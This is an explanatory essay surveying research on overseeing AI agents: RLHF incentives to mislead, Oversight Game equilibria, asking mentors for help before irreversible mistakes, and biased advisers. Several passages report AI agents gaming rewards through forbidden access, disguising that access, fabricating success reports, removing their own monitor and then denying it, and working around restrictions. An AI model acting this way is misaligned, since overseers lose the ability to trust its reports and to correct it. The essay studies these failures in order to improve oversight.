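Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people who had limited time, but not better at the tasks. The paper became a standard citation for the problem, but part of its evidence has since turned out to be weak. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the experiment in which models answer questions about a story. They found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model was never given the stories. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one experiment and did not repeat the tests with people. They still accept that optimising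 for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

A later experiment gives clearer evidence that the incentive can change what a model does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained three small models to answer questions with a search tool, and also gave them forbidden access to the correct answers. The reward depended on the final answer, not on how the model got it. The table shows how often each model used the forbidden access:

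| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Trained on the final answer | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| With a fixed monitor | 100% | 99.7% | 37.0% |
| With a monitor that trains too | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After training on the final answer alone, the models also presented forbidden answers as ordinary search results in 5–15% of cases. The monitor in the last row reads the whole record of the model's work and must cite evidence for any accusation. A separate language model checks each accusation and, if it holds up, rewards the monitor and penalises the monitored model. Because the monitor keeps learning, it can catch new ways of evading it. Training the models to check their own reasoning also stopped the forbidden access, but these models answered fewer questions correctly than those trained with the learning monitor. The researchers built the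 temptation into the task, so these figures don't indicate how often models cheat in ordinary use.

Studies of coding agents suggest that false reports are a practical problem. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), agents working from the command line fabricated success in 26% of their failed runs, typically once they could no longer recover. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds. Neither finding shows that RLHF was the cause, but the shopkeeper can't rely on her agent's summary to learn whether it has hidden something. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose when they withhold information and let users override that decision. An independent check of the full log would also protect her from an agent that doesn't disclose what it withholds.

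## Repeated oversight: when the assistant asks and when the human steps in

The shopkeeper's agent takes hundreds of steps a day, so she can't read a full log after every job. She has to choose which steps to check, and the agent has to choose which ones to bring to her. The Oversight Game of Overman and Bayati models a repeated interaction in which the human and the agent make these choices at the same time.

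### Two choices at every step

The game starts with an agent that developers have already trained. At each step, its **base policy** σ proposes an action, and nothing in the game changes σ. The assistant then chooses to **play**, which carries out the proposal, or to **ask**. Without waiting to see which, the human chooses to **trust** or to **oversee**:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
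| Assistant plays | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| Assistant asks | The proposal goes ahead | The human keeps it, replaces it or shuts the system down |

Both players then receive their rewards, the world moves to a new state, and they choose again. Both see the state, so the human learns nothing from the assistant's question. This is the off-switch game if there is only one step and the human always oversees and can only approve the action or shut the assistant down.

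If the assistant plays instead of asking, the human cannot override it, even if she is overseeing. Safety therefore depends on the assistant choosing to ask. Overman and Bayati exclude overrides because they want to know what would lead an assistant to accept correction when people can't force it to.

Users of real coding agents have other protections. According to figures on Anthropic's users reposted by CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but experienced users also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check blocks risky actions, and the agent then looks for another route. Neither protection depends on the agent deciding to ask, but an interruption only helps if it comes before the file is gone.

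### Asking is useless if nobody looks

In one of Overman and Bayati's test scenarios, a user tells an assistant to open a smart lock for everyone invited by email to tonight's party. The user hasn't said which emails count as invitations. If the assistant goes ahead unchecked, it has an 80% chance of a violation with a penalty of 40, which is an average loss of 32. Asking costs 3 and overseeing costs 3. Leaving aside the rest of the task, the score that both players receive is:

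| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant plays | −32 | −35 |
| Assistant asks | −35 | −6 |

The best pair of choices is for the assistant to ask and the human to oversee. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for the assistant to play and the human to trust, because asking lowers the payoff by 3 if the human isn't going to look, and looking lowers it by 3 if the assistant isn't going to ask. The shopkeeper and her agent were stuck in a similar way when the agent always reported "temporary files" and she always refused.

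The behavior the two settle into depends on how often the assistant asks and the human oversees at the start. If the human oversees with probability q, asking gains 32q − 3, so the assistant should ask only if she oversees more than about 9% of the time. If a shopkeeper properly checked only 3% of requests, her agent would learn to stop asking, and once it rarely asked, she would learn to stop checking.

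### When more autonomy can't hurt the human

Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which an assistant's switch from asking to playing in one state can't harm the human if it benefits the assistant.

One condition is that the game is a **Markov potential game**, in the sense defined by Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. Such a game has a function Φ of both players' policies, called the potential. Whenever one player changes policy and the other doesn't, the change in that player's expected total reward equals the change in Φ. Each player's value therefore splits into two parts:

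assistant's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy,

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the assistant's policy.

The other condition, the **ask-burden assumption**, is that the human's extra term never falls when the assistant switches from asking to playing. This rules out benefits of being asked that Φ doesn't include, such as a shopkeeper learning her way around her own disk.

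The proof takes three steps:

1. The assistant switches from asking to playing, and its value doesn't fall. The human's policy is the same as before, so the assistant's extra term is too. Φ therefore hasn't fallen.
2. By the ask-burden assumption, the human's extra term hasn't fallen either.
3. Her value is the sum of the two, so it hasn't fallen.

For example, suppose the switch raises Φ by 3 and the assistant gains 3. If avoiding an interruption is worth 1 to the human, she gains 4. If the interruption wouldn't have mattered to her but the question would have taught her something worth 5, she loses 2.

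The theorem is trivial when both players receive identical rewards, because their values are then equal and whatever raises one raises the other. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this, and they use identical rewards in both of their main experiments.

Even with different rewards, the theorem assumes most of what it proves. Subtracting the assistant's value from the human's shows that the change in her extra term is her gain minus the assistant's gain. The ask-burden assumption therefore means that she gains at least as much as the assistant from every switch to autonomy, so she can't lose when the assistant gains. The hard part is building an interface that satisfies the assumption.

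Requiring a potential is also restrictive. In a game with one decision, a potential exists only if a correction is worth as much to the assistant as to the human. If the players change their choices one at a time until they have gone round all four cells of the table, Φ must return to its starting value. The penalties for asking and overseeing cancel out around this loop, leaving the difference between what the correction is worth to each player, which must therefore be zero. The players can disagree about how annoying a question is, but not about how much it matters to stop a deletion. If stopping it saves the shopkeeper 100 but loses the agent its reward of 10 for finishing the task, the game has no potential.

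Designers of longer games can't verify this condition by checking each state separately. Leonardos and colleagues show that a game may not be a Markov potential game even when the decision in every state, taken alone, has a potential.

Overman and Bayati give one example with unequal rewards, in which the human can correct the assistant only by shutting it down. Shutdown is worth 0 to both. Being asked costs the human c and the assistant nothing, and the proposed action is worth at least as much to her as to the assistant. If she oversees with probability q, the assistant gains q times the action's value to it by switching from asking to playing. The human gains q times the action's value to her, plus c, so she gains at least as much as the assistant does. By the argument above, this game has a potential only if the action is worth the same to both, but the comparison of gains doesn't need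 one. The example excludes an assistant that values an action more than the human does, which is the kind she has most reason to worry about.

If the rewards match only roughly, a weaker guarantee holds. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the assistant can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1, the bound is 4 when γ is 0.9 and 40 when γ is 0.99.

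The theorem also assumes that the human's policy stays fixed. An extended version covers a series of switches from asking to playing, each of which benefits the assistant, but it still assumes the human's policy doesn't change. Suppose that in the smart-lock scenario the assistant starts by asking and the human by overseeing, for a score of −6. The human gets tired and switches to trusting, and the score falls to −35. The assistant then stops asking, which raises the score to −32. This last switch doesn't harm the human, as the theorem guarantees, but the pair's score is still 26 lower than at the start.

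### The least oversight that keeps things safe

Overman and Bayati prove more for a shared reward that subtracts a penalty λ whenever an unsafe action goes ahead, a second penalty for each question the assistant asks, and a third each time the human oversees. To specify this reward, a designer needs only the sizes of the three penalties and a list of the unsafe actions in each state, not the reward that produced the base policy.

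Policy pairs that never let an unsafe action through never incur the penalty, so the best of them is the one that loses the least reward to asking and overseeing. Neither player can reduce that loss alone without making an unsafe action possible. In the smart-lock scenario, under such a pair, the assistant asks and the human oversees when the assistant draws up the guest list and when it decides how long the guests' access should last. At every other point, the assistant plays and the human trusts.

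This result requires at least one safe pair to exist, so the human's corrections must be reliable wherever danger is unavoidable. It also doesn't guarantee that learning will find the pair. Leonardos and colleagues prove that players in a Markov potential game converge to a Nash equilibrium if each improves their own policy in small steps, but the assistant playing and the human trusting can also be a Nash equilibrium.

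A designer might hope that a large enough penalty would make every unsafe pair worse than the best safe one. Overman and Bayati put the required size at

λ > (cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)η),

where η is the smallest probability of a violation under any unsafe pair. Their proof, however, doesn't discount violations that happen late. Suppose λ = 50, γ = 0.99, and asking and overseeing together cost 0.2. A violation is certain at step 200 unless the assistant asks and the human oversees at each of the first 100 steps. The formula requires only that λ exceed 20. But at the start, the penalty counts as 50 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 6.7, and the oversight costs about 12.7. The pair therefore scores higher by accepting the violation. A penalty for a distant harm has to be much larger than the formula suggests.

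The shared reward says nothing about the user's task, so a separate result limits how much the task can suffer. Suppose each correction leaves the task worth at most ε less than if the base policy had carried on. Then the total loss is at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ).

With ε = 0.1, the bound is 1 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.99. It allows for a correction at every step, so the real loss may be much smaller. But if the human can only shut the agent down, ε includes the loss of all the work the agent would have done afterward, so the bound is not very reassuring.

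### Lava and smart locks

The first experiment takes place on a 10-by-12 grid. A base policy learned to reach a goal along dirt paths, and Overman and Bayati then put lava in three places on its route. The simulated human can recognise a dangerous move but doesn't know where the goal is, so her correction is a safe move chosen at random.

At first, the assistant asked about half the time and the human oversaw about half the time. Over 5,000 rounds of training, both rates fell to 28.2%. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 rounds, and the agent still reached the goal. A supervisor who could only recognise danger was enough here because the base policy could find its way back to the goal after each detour.

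The settings also made coordination easy. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 for asking, so asking next to lava was worthwhile if the human oversaw more than 0.2% of the time. Players who start at 50% are far from getting stuck with the assistant playing and the human trusting.

In a second version, asking reduced only the assistant's reward (by 0.05), and overseeing reduced only the human's (by 0.5). Violations again fell to zero. The assistant asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, so at least a fifth of the questions went unchecked. The theory gives little assurance in this version because, with κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the slack is 200, four times the penalty for entering lava.

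The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which users give incomplete instructions to assistants with access to email, payments and other tools. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a short sequence of steps, at most three of them risky. Both players, including the "human", were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each learned separately to answer with a single word, such as "PLAY" or "ASK". Overman and Bayati trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30, with these averages over ten runs:

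| | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% |
| "Human" oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Assistant asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |
| Test reward | about −20 | +8.4 |

Overman and Bayati write that the method reduces violations in these tasks, but they don't report a violation rate. We can estimate a rough one from the table. A violation can happen only if at least one model fails to intervene at a risky step. After training, this kind of failure occurred at no more than 0.8% of risky steps. Early in training, it occurred at about 28% if the two models' lapses were independent, and an unchecked risky step usually led to a violation. But the models had intervened at most risky steps from the start. The larger change was at safe steps, where they learned not to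 intervene.

Overman and Bayati calculate the results of simple fixed policies only for the smart-lock scenario. Always playing earns −32 over the whole task, and always asking and overseeing earns about −18. They report +21 for the selective policy, but they subtract the penalty for oversight at only one of the two risky decisions. If we subtract it at both and account for the 30% chance that the first check ends the task, the selective policy earns about +11, which is still better than either fixed policy.

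The experiment also lacks a comparison with a single model trained to flag risky steps. When both players have the same reward and see the same state, one model could in principle fill both roles. Overman and Bayati reply that separate learners are necessary when the players' penalties differ, and that they also intend the game to describe real people and their assistants.

### An overseer who gets tired

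In a lay summary for the 2026 ICML conference, Overman and Bayati explain that if an AI asks too often, "the human will stop giving useful responses". Their experiments don't include this effect. Every question carried the same penalty, and the answers from the model that played the human didn't get worse with repeated questions. The scenarios also guaranteed a safe next step whenever that model oversaw a question.

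In the smart-lock scenario, asking and overseeing together lower the payoff by 6. If the human's check catches a mistake in the guest list with probability r, it raises the payoff by 32r on average, so the check is worthwhile only if r is above 19%. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If the human caught mistakes at that rate, a check would add only about 4.4, and the best policy would be never to ask. No policy pair would be completely safe, so the minimum-oversight theorem would not apply.

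Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires. The test uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which should not go ahead without approval. A language model scores the risk of each action, and those above a threshold go to the reviewer. The reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. The table shows how many of the dangerous actions got through:

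| Reviews before fatigue | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything for review does worse because harmless actions use up attention needed for dangerous ones. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it and chose mostly hard cases, so the percentages aren't estimates for real teams. The direction of the effect is still plausible, since Anthropic's testers also refused the dangerous command less often later in a session.

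The Oversight Game could represent fatigue by including the human's tiredness in the state. Each question would then also make her later answers less reliable, so the assistant would have a reason to save its questions for the steps with the highest stakes.

### When only the assistant knows about the danger

The Oversight Game assumes the human can see how risky a step is. Tong's 2026 model keeps the same four moves but gives each player private information. The human knows her reward parameter θ, which determines what each outcome is worth to her. The assistant knows the quality of its proposal, ω, which determines how likely each outcome is. The proposal's value depends on both. The model is a **contextual bandit**, which means one round's action doesn't change the physical situation in the next. Only the players' beliefs carry over between rounds.

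In Tong's warehouse example, a retrieval is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is faulty. She thinks a fault is 30% likely, so approving looks worth +49 to her. Asking her would reduce the payoff by 100, and she would still approve, so the robot goes ahead without asking even though it knows the shelf is faulty.

If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she would stop it. How much the team gains from this depends on how likely she is to mind such accidents. Say the robot gives equal odds to an operator with the payoffs above and to one who would want the item fetched either way. Compared with a robot that never asks, the average gain per retrieval is:

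| When the robot asks | What the operator does | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only when it finds a fault | Takes the question as a warning | 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = +96 |
| Only when it finds a fault | Ignores it | −0.3 × 100 = −30 |
| Before every retrieval | Learns nothing from it | −100 |

In the last row, the robot always asks, so she is right to keep her belief at 30% when it does. At that belief, approving is still worth +49 to her.

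Bayes' rule shows how rare questions must be to work as warnings. After a question, the operator stops the robot only if she believes a fault is more than 34% likely. Suppose the robot asks about every faulty shelf and some sound ones. In the example, it could ask about up to 84% of sound shelves and she would still stop it, because she was already close to 34%. When faults are rare, though, even a low rate of needless questions can make real warnings ineffective. If only 1% of shelves are faulty, the robot can ask about no more than 2% of the sound ones before she stops heeding its questions.

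### Learning from accidents or from warnings

If the operator doesn't treat questions as warnings at first, repetition can correct this. Tong analyses two ways this can happen, both for a robot that repeatedly faces the same kind of retrieval with the same hidden fault.

In **passive learning**, the robot acts and the operator watches what happens. In the warehouse example, a retrieval from a faulty shelf topples a stack or drops a load 90% of the time, and one from a sound shelf never does, so the first accident reveals the fault, after about 1.1 retrievals on average. The operator needs no knowledge of shelves, but she learns of the fault only after the damage.

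Learning takes longer when the outcomes are ambiguous. Tong measures the distance L from the operator's current belief to the threshold of 34% on the log-odds scale, where each observation adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. If a retrieval from a faulty shelf adds η on average, and no single outcome adds more than M, the expected number of retrievals before the operator's belief passes the threshold is between L/η and (L + M)/η.

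Suppose the payoffs are the same, but a fault, which the robot knows about from the start, only raises the rate of dropped loads from 10% to 20%. The operator needs between 4 and 20 retrievals on average if she initially believes a fault is 30% likely, and between 88 and 104 if she starts at 1%.

In **active signalling**, the robot asks every time it knows of a fault, even though the operator won't react immediately. Tong assumes that the operator chooses whether to trust or oversee the robot before she considers the question, and updates her belief only for the next round. The first retrieval therefore goes ahead, and the team also loses 100 for the question. From the second round on, an operator who minds accidents stops the robot every time.

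If b is the probability that she minds, the total discounted gain over never asking is

(b × γ × 840 − 100) / (1 − γ).

With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this is 2,780. It would be 3,200 if she reacted in the same round, so the delay reduces it by 420. Signalling is worthwhile when b is above about 13%, compared with 12% for an operator who reacts at once.

This policy is deliberately simple. The robot keeps asking forever, even if the operator approves every time. Tong leaves open what the best policy would be, and doesn't compare signalling with learning from accidents.

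In the warehouse example, the total discounted loss for an operator who minds is about 1,840 if the robot signals from the start and about 1,813 if it waits for the first accident before it begins to ask. The losses are close because the first retrieval goes wrong either way, and an accident is almost as informative as a warning. When outcomes are ambiguous, signalling from the start is much better, because each further retrieval adds an average loss of 840 while the operator makes up her mind.

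Both approaches let the first retrieval go ahead. An interface can also prevent the accident in that retrieval if it makes the robot wait for an answer and the operator already knows that a question means the robot has found a fault.

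## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

When a warehouse robot topples a stack, the damage is expensive, but the operator learns from it and the robot carries on. Other mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of the shop's accounts or missing a tumour on an X-ray. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees are unsuitable for tasks where such mistakes are possible, because they learn by trying every option and seeing what happens.

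### Why a small average loss is not enough

The usual guarantee is that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average regret per round approaches zero. Suppose an assistant has a 0.99 chance of avoiding disaster in each round. Its chance of avoiding disaster for 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

The total risk over the whole run has to approach zero, not just the average risk per round. If total regret grows as √T, the average risk is 10% per round in a run of 100 rounds and 1% in a run of 10,000, but the chance of surviving the run falls from about 1 in 38,000 to practically zero.

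Trial and error can't reliably avoid mistakes that cannot be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible environments. In one, action a earns a reward of 1 every round, and action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An assistant that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, and it can't recover from a wrong guess.

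Many regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible or that the environment resets. Others compare the assistant only with what was still achievable after its mistakes, so an assistant that has wiped the disk can still score perfectly.

### A mentor who shows what to do

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, a paper first released in 2024, add a mentor. In each round, the assistant sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks. The mentor replies with the action she would take herself, and the assistant takes it. (When the assistant asks in the Oversight Game, the human instead reviews its proposal.)

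The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of getting through the whole run. The assistant never sees these payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is

log(mentor's chance of getting through the run) − log(assistant's chance).

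A regret of 0.1 means that the assistant's chance is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of the mentor's. The benchmark here is the mentor, whereas for assistance regret it is the best possible pair of policies. The aim is for both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the assistant asks a question to approach zero as T grows.

To ask less often, the assistant has to apply old answers to new cases. If a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a similar spot of 3.1 mm. Plaut and colleagues call this **local generalization**. Formally, if the assistant uses the mentor's answer for a similar input instead of her answer for the actual one, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

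This fails if the risk changes sharply between similar cases. Suppose the law requires the shopkeeper to keep invoices for seven years. Deleting one after 6.9 years is then much worse than deleting one after 7.1. Plaut and colleagues reply that a suitable measure of distance would put these cases far apart. The assistant doesn't need to know L, but it needs to find the distance to the nearest earlier case. They acknowledge that existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs may not measure the right distance.

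### Why similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, an assistant that rarely asks can fail if the mentor's answers follow no pattern. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is safe at the edges but becomes riskier towards the middle, as fast as L allows. Its average risk across the section is L/(4f).

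An answer in one section reveals nothing about the next. An assistant that has asked in only a few sections guesses wrong about half the time, so its total regret is roughly

T/2 × L/(4f) = LT/(8f).

With L = 1, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 32,000 sections, the assistant can know the right action in at most about 3% of the sections. Its regret is nearly 4, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. As the number of rounds T grows, the worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero for any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T.

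### The algorithm, step by step

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that is simple enough to learn. One version requires the class to have a finite **VC dimension**, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. This version also requires inputs that aren't too concentrated on a few values.

Suppose a doctor ignores spots below some size and operates on larger ones. A policy of this kind can give either answer for a single spot. But it can't operate on the smaller of two spots and ignore the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. Put the sizes on a scale from 0 to 1, with the doctor's cut-off at 0.4. For a run of a million rounds, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

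1. The assistant lists possible cut-offs, 0.0001 apart, and gives them equal weight.
2. In a random 10% of rounds, it asks the doctor and lowers the weight of every cut-off that disagrees with her answer.
3. In the other rounds, it draws a cut-off at random, favouring those with more weight, and sees which action that cut-off recommends.
4. It finds the nearest spot on record for which the doctor chose that action. If the distance is more than 0.0001, it asks her, follows her answer and records it.
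5. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

Suppose the assistant draws a cut-off of 0.3 for a spot of size 0.35, so the cut-off favors operating. The doctor has never operated on a spot smaller than 0.4, so the nearest spot she operated on is at least 0.05 away, and the assistant asks. For a spot of 0.39997, the assistant might draw a cut-off that is slightly too low, find that she operated on a spot of 0.40004, and operate by mistake. By local generalization, this mistake adds at most 0.00007L to the risk.

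The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the assistant makes about 100 mistakes in a million rounds, each adding at most 0.0001L to the risk. That gives a total regret of about 0.01L. With L = 1, the results for different lengths of run are:

| Rounds planned | Distance that triggers a question | Rounds with a random question | Total regret, without constants and logarithms |
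|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 32% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 3% | 0.001 |

The total risk is lower in longer runs because the assistant uses a stricter distance check from the start. The assistant also asks in a smaller share of rounds in longer runs, but the doctor still answers about 100,000 questions in the million-round run. With ten features instead of one, the assistant asks at random in 72% of a million rounds, and the last column rises to 0.52. For inputs as complex as a real X-ray, the theorem mainly shows what is possible in principle.

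### When actions change what comes next

The regret used so far compares the mentor and the assistant on the same inputs. But on the shopkeeper's disk, a deletion changes the inputs the agent gets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) extends the result to this case. It compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the assistant and one by the mentor, so an assistant that ruins the disk early loses reward in every later round.

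The method is nearly the same as before. Because the assistant never sees payoffs, the earlier guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. "Catastrophe" can mean failing to reach a chosen set of states, so the assistant must be about as likely as the mentor to reach any given set. It therefore earns nearly the same reward as the mentor.

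A single wrong action can now affect up to T later rounds, which makes the regret bound about T times larger. With one feature, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, this regret is about 3% of the maximum reward, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features it is 53%, so the guarantee is weak.

### Delegating to an adviser

Earlier models also allowed for lasting state, but their assistants used explicit hypotheses about the world instead of a measure of similarity. In Kosoy's **delegative reinforcement learning**, the assistant has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behavior. It repeatedly draws one according to its current belief and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while.

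Before each action, the assistant checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, it treats the action as safe, because Kosoy assumes that the adviser never does anything that destroys long-term value. If not, it lets her act and learns from what she does.

The adviser doesn't have to be skilled, as long as she has at least some fixed chance of taking the best action in each state, even one in a hundred. The assistant can then learn to do better than she does, whereas an assistant that always delegated to her might do no better than someone choosing at random among safe actions.

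### Assuming the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many hypotheses and environments that depend on the whole history. Their agent collects its most probable world-models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models. The agent asks the mentor for help at random, with a higher probability when she might earn much more reward than its own plan would. If its plan has a worst-case value of zero, it always asks.

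The agent's caution comes from models that predict disasters nobody has seen. The true world-model has a twin that makes the same predictions until, say, the accounts disappear, and then predicts zero reward forever. While the accounts exist, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If β is high enough, the agent probably keeps the twin in its set and so won't delete the accounts. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 1% and its twin is a hundredth as likely. With β = 0.999999, the chance that the agent is ever the first to delete the accounts is at most 1%.

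The designers don't have to list the disasters in advance, because the result covers any event that a program within set limits on time and memory can recognise. But the agent is just as cautious about harmless new events, and computing its beliefs is infeasible except in very simple cases.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as −L. After many good rewards, it therefore expects that trying anything new could lose it much more than it could gain. A mentor takes over whenever the agent values its best plan at −1 or less. Mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from them. With γ = 0.9, these random periods still take up about 19% of rounds after a million rounds, and about 3% after a billion.

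The models compare as follows, with constants and logarithms left out of the rates:

| Model | What the human must do | What it guarantees | How often it calls on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never destroy long-term value, and sometimes take the best action | Average regret against the best possible policy of about (1 − γ)^(1/4) | About (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times in total |
| Cohen and Hutter | Never cause the feared event | At least the mentor's reward in the limit, and probably never the first to cause the event | With a probability that falls to zero, at no stated rate |
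| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never cause the feared event | Close to the best mentor or better in all but about T^(2/3) rounds, and never the first to cause the event if L is large enough | In about T^(2/3) rounds |
| Plaut and colleagues, same inputs, one feature | Follow one learnable policy that is almost always safe | Nearly the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | About T^(5/6) times |
| Plaut and colleagues, lasting state, one feature | Follow one learnable policy | Total reward within about T^(3/4) of the mentor's | About T^(3/4) times |

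Kosoy's adviser has to act the least. If the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 16 times as long, she acts only twice as often, and the average regret halves. But the list of hypotheses has to include the true one, and the bounds grow faster than the length of the list. With 100 hypotheses, the bounds are multiplied by more than 1,000.

### What if the mentor is wrong?

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. If she is 99.9% safe in each round, she has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without an irreversible mistake, and an assistant with no regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if no mentor for a job is almost always safe, perhaps people should not use AI for it.

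In these models, the mentor chooses an action herself instead of approving one the agent proposes. This helps because, as Cohen and Hutter note, a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that she would never carry out herself. Some of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command might never have typed it themselves.

But the shopkeeper must also know what to do in situations she would never have got into herself. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this difficulty about their own agent. Suppose a coding agent stops halfway through moving the shop's database and asks her for the next step. She would never have started the move, and she may not know how to finish it or safely undo it.

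The assistant can also repeat the human's mistakes. In the X-ray example, it records her wrong answer and applies it to similar spots without asking again. In Kosoy's model, if the adviser takes an unsafe action once, the assistant rules out every hypothesis in which she would never take it, and may come to treat the action as safe. In Cohen and Hutter's model, once the mentor has caused an event, the guarantee no longer covers that event, so the agent may cause it again.

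Ebtekar and Cohen's agent tolerates some mistakes if L is large. If L is 1,000 times what is needed to stop the agent from being the first to cause an event, the agent's own plans can't cause any of the event's first 36 occurrences. Events that are more complicated to describe require a larger L, but a larger L makes the agent hand over control more readily.

Fatigue is harder to handle because Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy never changes. A doctor who answers 100,000 questions will probably be less careful at the end than at the start. Spreading the questions among several doctors would help only if they all followed nearly the same policy.

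If there is no suitable mentor, the assistant may have the option of doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an assistant that chooses between following a given policy and abstaining. The assistant experiments only on inputs familiar enough that a mistake can't be catastrophic. Abstaining suits an agent that can leave a folder alone, but not one that has already started moving a database, because stopping partway may itself cause damage.

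## Advice and stated confidence from an assistant with aims of its own

An assistant that abstains or asks a mentor for help gives up part of the job, so an assistant that gains something each time a person uses it has a reason to avoid both. When the human and the assistant share a reward, messages could fail because there are too few words or because the human doesn't understand them. If they don't share a reward, the human also has to consider what the assistant gains if she believes its message.

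In October 2026, AI companies reported behaviour by their systems that is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the assistant and the human share a reward. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one OpenAI agent removed its monitor during a coding job and then told the programmer it had not; OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and could not say whether its agents had been overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Anthropic calls the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier.

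Neither report establishes that the agents had lasting aims of their own. But economists have worked out what a listener should believe when an adviser has aims of its own.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

**Cheap talk** is a message that the listener can't verify and that doesn't itself change the sender's payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's can still reveal which of several ranges the truth lies in, but nothing more precise. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, fixed errors in one of the proofs, but the theorem stands. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through the standard example, which applies to the shop as follows.

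The agent advises the shopkeeper on what share of her budget to spend on online storage. The right share, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows it. Her loss is the squared distance between the share she spends and x. The agent's loss is the squared distance between the share she spends and x + 0.1, perhaps because its maker sells storage.

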